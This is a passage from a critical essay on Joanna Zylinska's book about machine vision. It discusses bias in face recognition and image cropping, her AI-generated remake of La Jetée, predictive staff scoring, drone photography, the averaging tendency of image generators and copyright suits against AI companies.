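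These gaps are moderate, but the design made them worse. Two faces often had nearly equal scores, and the tool still kept one and cut out the other. Everyone who posted the same picture got the same crop.

Zylinska discusses an artwork that shows a similar effect. For *Identity Turns on a Pixel When the World Becomes a Picture*, Murad Khan and Shinji Toya started with a photograph of a young man whom a commercial face recognition program had labelled "Asian". They gradually changed it with another program, adding facial hair and a cropped haircut, until the label became "White". They found that the label changed between two images that differed by a single pixel.

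Any system with a cutoff has a point where a tiny change alters the result, just as one mark can separate a pass from a fail. The single pixel is therefore weaker evidence against machine learning than Zylinska suggests, and a program could report its uncertainty instead of one label. Labelling faces by race is a bigger problem, because it assumes that race can be determined from a face, and adjusting the cutoff would not change that.

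Twitter's design chief, Dantley Davis, responded to the cropping complaints by saying the company was at fault and would fix the tool. Zylinska found this predictable. She draws on Safiya Noble, who argues in *Algorithms of Oppression* that such failures are part of how the web works, not just glitches. Zylinska adds that correcting biased data can strengthen an unjust system, because surveillance becomes more efficient when it recognises everyone equally well.

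The cropping case ended much as she might have wished, and measuring the bias helped make the argument for giving up the tool. Yee and colleagues concluded that fairness measurements alone could not capture the harm of a demeaning crop, and recommended removing the automatic crop so that users could decide for themselves. In May 2021, Twitter began showing photos of standard shapes in full in its phone apps.

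### Accuracy and use

Face recognition is a harder case because many of its users don't want to give it up. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, scores how similar two lists are, and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. It can miss a true match, which is a false negative, or match two different people, which is a false positive. NIST, the US standards institute, tested such systems on 18.27 million images for a 2019 study. NIST researcher Patrick Grother said at the time that a false negative may only mean a second try at unlocking a phone, whereas a false positive in a search of many faces can put the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

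The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the ten best systems in NIST's March 2025 results made, on average, about 23 times as many false positives for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. The rate was 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35.

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gave newer figures for one system at a single threshold, for men aged 20 to 35 compared with other men from the same country. The system wrongly matched about one pair in 24,000 for Poland, one in 1,600 for Vietnam and one in 1,550 for Ghana. At those rates, a police search that compared one such man with 100,000 others, one by one, would produce on average about 4 false matches if all the men were Polish and about 65 if all were Ghanaian. A stricter threshold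 would lower both numbers but miss more true matches.

Zylinska quotes Thorsten Thies of Cognitec, a German company that supplies face recognition to governments, as saying that dark-skinned people are harder to photograph well. She rejects this as an excuse, and the evidence on false positives supports her. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting mainly raises false negatives, while false positive rates differ between groups even in excellent photographs. One possible cause is that the training data contained too few faces from a group.

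That cause suggests a remedy. The Federation of American Scientists notes that systems from East Asia do better on East Asian faces, and Western systems on white ones. Some developers have considerably reduced their systems' racial gaps in accuracy since 2018, although others' gaps have grown. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that the gap in practice is only about 1.5 to 1. However, NIST's tests use fairly good photographs, and there is some evidence that gaps widen on harder ones.

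Such errors had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. The police had no other evidence against him. More accurate software might have prevented his arrest, but so might a rule against searching with such a picture or arresting someone based only on a match.

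Zylinska's argument is strongest when a correct match causes the harm. The Chinese government uses face recognition to track Uyghurs, and a more accurate system would track them better. The case of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, supports her argument only in part. Its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and better software could have reduced those errors. But the company had also installed the system mainly in neighbourhoods where most people were not white, which fairer training data would not have changed.

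Her claim is therefore about use. It shows that accuracy alone cannot justify a use, though not that reducing errors is pointless. Greater accuracy can even increase the total number of mistakes if it leads more police forces and shops to install the software.

### The Recognition Machine

Zylinska's example of a better machine is *The Recognition Machine* (2018), an artwork by Antje Van Wichelen with Michael Murtaugh and Nicolas Malevé that looks like a photo booth. A visitor has her picture taken, and software assigns her face one of seven labels: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or neutral. The software looks for a similar emotion in a collection of nineteenth-century anthropometric photographs, which colonial-era researchers took to measure and classify people, and prints the result. The visitor may keep the print, and the artists invite her to explore the archive further.

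The labels are often doubtful, and that is part of the work. A visitor whose tired face is labelled "disgust" gets some sense of what it is like to be misread. Beside her is someone from the archive whom an earlier system classified without consent. Unlike the people in the archive, she can laugh and leave. Michelsen's objection to Rettberg applies here too, because not everyone is free to play with a classifier.

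Building on this work, Zylinska demands that a nontrivial perception machine be antiracist and "counterimperialist". She takes the idea of counterimperialism from Ariella Aïsha Azoulay, who argues that photography developed alongside empire and helped empires treat people and places as raw material. Zylinska doesn't specify how to build her machine because it is a conceptual framework, but her criticisms imply some practical rules.

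The makers of a model would have to say where its pictures came from and give the people in them a say, which would be very hard when a model starts from 17 billion Instagram images. A police force would have to know the error rates for each group on pictures like those it actually uses. At present it mostly can't, because there are no large collections of poor-quality surveillance images with reliable names and demographic details. Lawmakers would have to forbid some uses no matter how accurate the software became, and anyone a system flagged would need a way to see the match and contest it.

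Checking error rates creates a further difficulty, because testers must first sort people into the groups they want to compare. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for race. Yee and colleagues took ethnic labels from Wikidata and fitted them to US census categories. Anyone building an antiracist machine would have to keep racial categories for audits while preventing the software from assigning them to the people it analyzes.

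## Whether artists can turn image generators to their own ends

Laws and better engineering can change image software, but Zylinska, as an artist, is also interested in what people can do while using it. Like Flusser's envisioners, she tries to turn the apparatus against itself, in a set of bad drone pictures and a film made with two AI models.

She calls the approach behind the film AUTO-FOTO-KINO, after automation, photography and cinema. It means letting machines produce a flow of images and choosing for oneself where to cut it. Deleuze thought cinema, unlike photography, could free sight from its habits. Zylinska thinks this contrast has weakened now that phones take photographs at the speed of video and still pictures stream past on screens.

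### Remaking "La Jetée"

Chris Marker made *La Jetée* (1962) almost entirely from black-and-white photographs. Its hero has remembered a woman's face since childhood, when he saw her on the viewing platform at Orly airport just before something violent happened. After a third world war, survivors live underground in Paris, and experimenters send him through time because his mental images are so strong. He meets the woman in the past and brings back a power supply from the future. At the end he runs towards her on the platform and realises, as he dies, that this is the scene he witnessed as a boy.

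For her nine-minute version, *A Gift of the World (Oedipus on the Jetty)* (2021), Zylinska trained StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, on stills from Marker's film. It produced several hundred images in the same style. Many contain extra noses, hair and eyes, and some of the eyes look like kidneys. For the script, she gave Marker's opening line to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model trained on millions of web pages. She inserted a few more of Marker's lines into its text, edited it lightly and kept some of the mistakes. Then she picked and ordered the images by intuition and added stock sound, including choral voices.

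In Marker's film the woman is mostly a face the hero longs for. The art historian Griselda Pollock calls it a "psychically masculine film", though she also sees other ways to watch it. The new script opens with a mother and son, but it soon becomes unclear who is who. The woman calls herself "a dreamer, a man", and the hero learns that he will be his own father. Zylinska argues that these shifts in identity dissolve both the Oedipal plot, in which a son desires his mother and competes with his father, and the myth of the white man who saves the world.

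Her reading suits the middle of the script better than the end, where a male hero still rescues the woman, taking her back to the world and promising to keep her alive. GPT-2 also mixed up its characters whatever the subject, so the feminist meaning comes from Zylinska's decision to keep the confusion and from her interpretation of it. She obscures this when she writes that the film "dreamt itself" as a feminist intervention. Shortly before, she criticises engineers for talking about networks as if they dreamed, because this lets them avoid responsibility for their programming decisions, but artists should be open about their decisions too.

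The film continues what Zylinska called a "feminist counterapocalypse" in her 2018 book *The End of Man*. She objects that stories of a single end for everyone hide the people disasters already harm, and often make a powerful man the saviour. She notes that Covid-19 killed people unequally, while some of the very rich left for New Zealand and Fiji.

### From best guesses to staff scores

Marker's experimenters choose their traveller because of his mental images. In her next chapter, Zylinska asks whether such images help everyone to make the future, and she starts with two neuroscientists. Antonio Damasio describes consciousness as a "movie-in-the-brain", with images of sounds, touches and feelings as well as sights. People choose what to do partly by comparing images of possible actions and their results. Anil Seth holds that the brain perceives the world only indirectly, by guessing what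 caused the signals it gets from the senses and revising the guess when new signals don't fit.

Suppose a woman wakes at night and sees a dark shape by the door. A coat usually hangs there, so she starts out 95% sure that it is the coat and gives a 5% chance to a person. Then the shape seems to move. Say a coat gives that impression 10% of the time and a person 80%. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a person is

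(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30.

The coat is still the best guess, but she will probably look again. Seth calls perception a "controlled hallucination" because the brain produces what she sees and sensory signals constrain it.

Seth rejects the idea that the brain builds an inner picture of the world, so Zylinska has to reintroduce images herself. She argues that he leaves open what form the brain's predictions take, and concludes that "we photograph ourselves into being" and that our images of the world also make it what it is for us. She accepts that matter exists whether or not anyone perceives it. In the example, the woman's guess that the coat is a burglar affects what she sees and does, but doesn't change the coat itself.

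Zylinska also discusses Hewlett-Packard, which by 2013 was scoring its more than 300,000 workers on how likely they were to quit and sending these "Flight Risk" scores to managers. She argues that such scores can create "bad workers", because they mark people as unreliable before they have done anything and encourage managers to punish them.

Showing managers the scores could make workers more or less likely to leave. Suppose 100 workers each have a score of 40%, and 40 of them would leave if nobody saw the scores. Perhaps 60 would leave if managers stopped promoting them, but only 20 if managers offered them raises. Labad expects more workers to leave, but a company that pays for warnings about resignations may well want to prevent them. Zylinska gives no evidence of what Hewlett-Packard's managers did. To measure the scores' effect, the company would have had to withhold them for a random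 group of workers and compare how many left.

Zylinska's conclusion that prediction helps to make the future holds only if somebody receives the prediction and can change the outcome. A rain forecast can lead people to leave a beach, but it doesn't cause the rain. Zylinska lists weather forecasting alongside marketing and crime prevention without drawing this distinction.

The step from brains to companies is an analogy, and the Hewlett-Packard case doesn't depend on it. The two are somewhat alike, because in Seth's theory predictions guide the actions that keep a body alive, so brains, like companies, change what they predict. But when a manager misjudges a worker, the worker suffers for it and the manager may never find out, whereas someone who misjudges a stair falls herself. Zylinska openly calls photographing the future a metaphor, and thinks metaphors can bring things about. She also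 worries that Seth's talk of signals and inferences helps people who want to present prediction as a job that machines do better. Her own analogy has a similar risk, because it makes scoring staff look like a natural extension of eyesight.

### Pictures from a crashed drone

If images help to make the future, the viewpoint people make them from matters. Zylinska looks at the Instagram hashtag #amazingdroneposts, where mountains, ice and towers appear from high above as flat patterns with strong lines. She thinks such pictures let viewers feel they own places they have no bond with. The architecture theorist Mark Dorrian makes a similar point about eighteenth-century England, where slanting views from above helped new landowners make their claims look natural.

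For *Feminist with a Drone*, Zylinska bought a toy drone in December 2020 and flew it in a small park in south-west London, two to ten metres above the ground. She reports the results in mock field notes. The drone flew off while landing, and she found it the next day in another part of the park. Later it lost a propeller, and after she fitted a new one it could no longer take off properly. She had a few wobbly, smeared pictures, which she named "loser images".

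The name refers to the artist and writer Hito Steyerl, who had defended the "poor image", the degraded copy that circulates online. The crash was bad luck, but Zylinska chose a toy and kept its failures to reject the commanding view. The pictures show that a flying camera doesn't have to make its operator look like a master of the landscape. She then used Same Energy, a visual search engine, to find similar pictures among millions from Reddit, Instagram and Pinterest, and arranged them in grids. She wanted to get away from individual authorship, though she says little about how the way the software measured similarity affected the choice of pictures.

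In her conclusion, Zylinska suggests that photography is becoming "sensography", a medium that depends on sensors and measuring instruments as much as on lenses. Her example is a virtual-reality app that lets people explore Antarctica and Machu Picchu. Its designers took about 50,000 photographs and used photogrammetry, which finds the same point in several pictures and calculates its position in space from the different angles. The headset adjusts the view as the wearer's head moves.

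The app also asks its users to take pictures with a virtual camera. It displayed Zylinska's pictures in frames in its own gallery, but she found no easy way to export them and had to take screenshots to use them elsewhere. This is a good example of Flusser's apparatus, because users pick the view while the company decides what they can do with the picture. Sensography is a looser idea. It describes the headset well, but a stream of head movements doesn't look like a photograph, so it fits badly with Zylinska's definition of photography by resemblance.

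### The pull of the average

Steyerl is much less hopeful about generated images than about poor images. In her 2023 essay "Mean Images", she argues that generators return statistical averages of what people have put online, and that these averages reproduce society's prejudices. "Mean" in the title means both average and nasty. She compares the results to the composite portraits of Francis Galton, who superimposed photographs of convicts in the nineteenth century to look for a criminal type. Her 2025 book *Medium Hot* also discusses the energy and low-paid labour used to make such pictures. If she is right, an artist who uses a generator starts from what is already most common.

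A diffusion model calculates averages, but its finished pictures aren't simple averages. It is trained to minimise the squared error in each guess at the clean picture, so its best guess is the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind the noise. If half the portraits in the training data face left and half face right, the first guess from pure noise is a blur of both. The model moves only slightly towards that blur, then guesses again. Random variations in the noise soon favour one side, and the result is a sharp face looking left or right.

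Image generators also tend to produce typical pictures for other reasons. A model seldom produces what is rare in its training data. Many generators also use guidance, which compares the model's prediction with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Stronger guidance makes pictures match the prompt more closely but vary less.

Zylinska partly avoided this by training her image model on a single film. The influence of the training data is clearer in her script, where she recognises fairy tales, hero quests and video games, the stock plots of the web pages GPT-2 learned from.

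In *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026) studied what happens when many people use image generators together on Artbreeder, a website where users combine pictures and written prompts to make new images. At its daily "remix parties", everyone starts from the same picture and builds on the others' versions. The data covered 130,882 images from 368 parties between April 2024 and May 2025.

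The researchers represented each image's content as a list of 1,024 numbers. They used half the parties to estimate how common each kind of image was, then scored images from the other half as more novel the less likely they were. The table gives the estimated change in a new image's novelty, in standard deviations, for an increase of one standard deviation in each factor.

| Factor | Change in novelty |
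| --- | --- |
| Novelty of the images it came from | +0.457 |
| Novelty of the written prompt | +0.253 |
| Difference between the source images | +0.030 |
| Number of source images | −0.130 |
| Time since the party began | −0.010 |

Over time the pictures drifted towards common themes, such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture. The direct effect of time was tiny, although the total drift may be larger, because duller pictures also lead to duller remixes. Users' inputs mattered far more. Mixing more images made the result more typical, which fits Steyerl's argument, while an unusual prompt made it less typical. Users gave images about 4% more likes for each standard deviation of novelty, but remixed novel images slightly less often.

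The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show that the generators caused the drift. People who copy and alter one another's work by hand also tend to converge, and the party rules included keeping something of the original. The study measures novelty only by how statistically unusual an image is, so a botched picture can score well.

Other research finds a similar split between individuals and groups. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) summarizes two studies of an online art platform. In the first, text-to-image generators raised the novelty and market value of individual artists' work, while average novelty across the platform fell. In the second, people who used AI contributed a larger amount of novel work because they made more pieces, although the average piece was less novel. Users also contribute to the narrowing. According to *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts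 in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), people's prompts are growing more alike, and similar prompts are associated with less varied pictures.

This evidence does not rule out the kind of work Zylinska wants. Someone who gives a generator unusual material can get unusual results, even if most people's pictures become more alike.

### Other people's pictures

Many artists object instead that companies trained these systems on their work without asking or paying them. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway in a case that began in January 2023. The website ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) calls it the first copyright suit against generative AI companies and notes that it has moved slowly.

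The main questions are still undecided. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that on September 28, 2026 the judge granted the artists more time, over Stability AI's opposition, and moved the hearing to September 29, 2027. The hearing will address whether the plaintiffs can represent a wider class of artists and whether the judge can settle any claims without a trial, and no trial date has been set. Meanwhile, copyright owners keep suing. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright suits in that month alone.

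Zylinska condemns the way AI companies extract human and natural resources, but she doesn't say whether artists should be able to refuse or what anyone owes them. This omission is more awkward because her defence of loser images praises "pirated" pictures and an "ethical piracy" that goes against established ways of owning and distributing knowledge. She also trained her own model on another artist's film. An artist who reworks one film, names it and comments on it is doing something different from a company that copies billions of pictures to sell a service that may compete with the people who made them. Zylinska could use that difference to separate good piracy from bad, but she would need to say whether it rests on scale, credit, profit or harm.

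### How long an opening lasts

Flusser's warning that apparatuses absorb resistance and improve by it applies to Zylinska's methods. Developers treat extra eyes and muddled pronouns as faults to fix, and artists who publish these faults help developers find them. Once a fault is fixed, it can return as a style. Anyone can now ask a generator for a tilted, blurry drone picture or a portrait in the manner of an early GAN. Zylinska knows this happens with cameras, and dismisses Lomography, the fashion for deliberately flawed film photographs, as hipster nostalgia. Loser images could easily become a similar fashion.

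She partly answers the warning by saying that she expects the openings she finds to close. GPT-3 appeared while she was finishing her film, and she writes that 2021 may have been a unique moment, when the models were still strange enough to reveal how they worked. She treats their obsolescence as part of the artwork, and says that people will have to keep rebuilding any better perception machine. She claims only "a small margin of freedom" inside a system with no outside. In *A Máquina de Percepção de Joanna Zylinska*, a favourable Brazilian review from 2025, Torraca and Ponciano also stress these openings within the system and her habit of finding value in its failures, but they don't ask what happens once engineers fix those failures.

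A short-lived work can still succeed if it changes how people look at later images. Zylinska describes in detail her experience of making the film and flying the drone, but offers no evidence about the people who saw the results.
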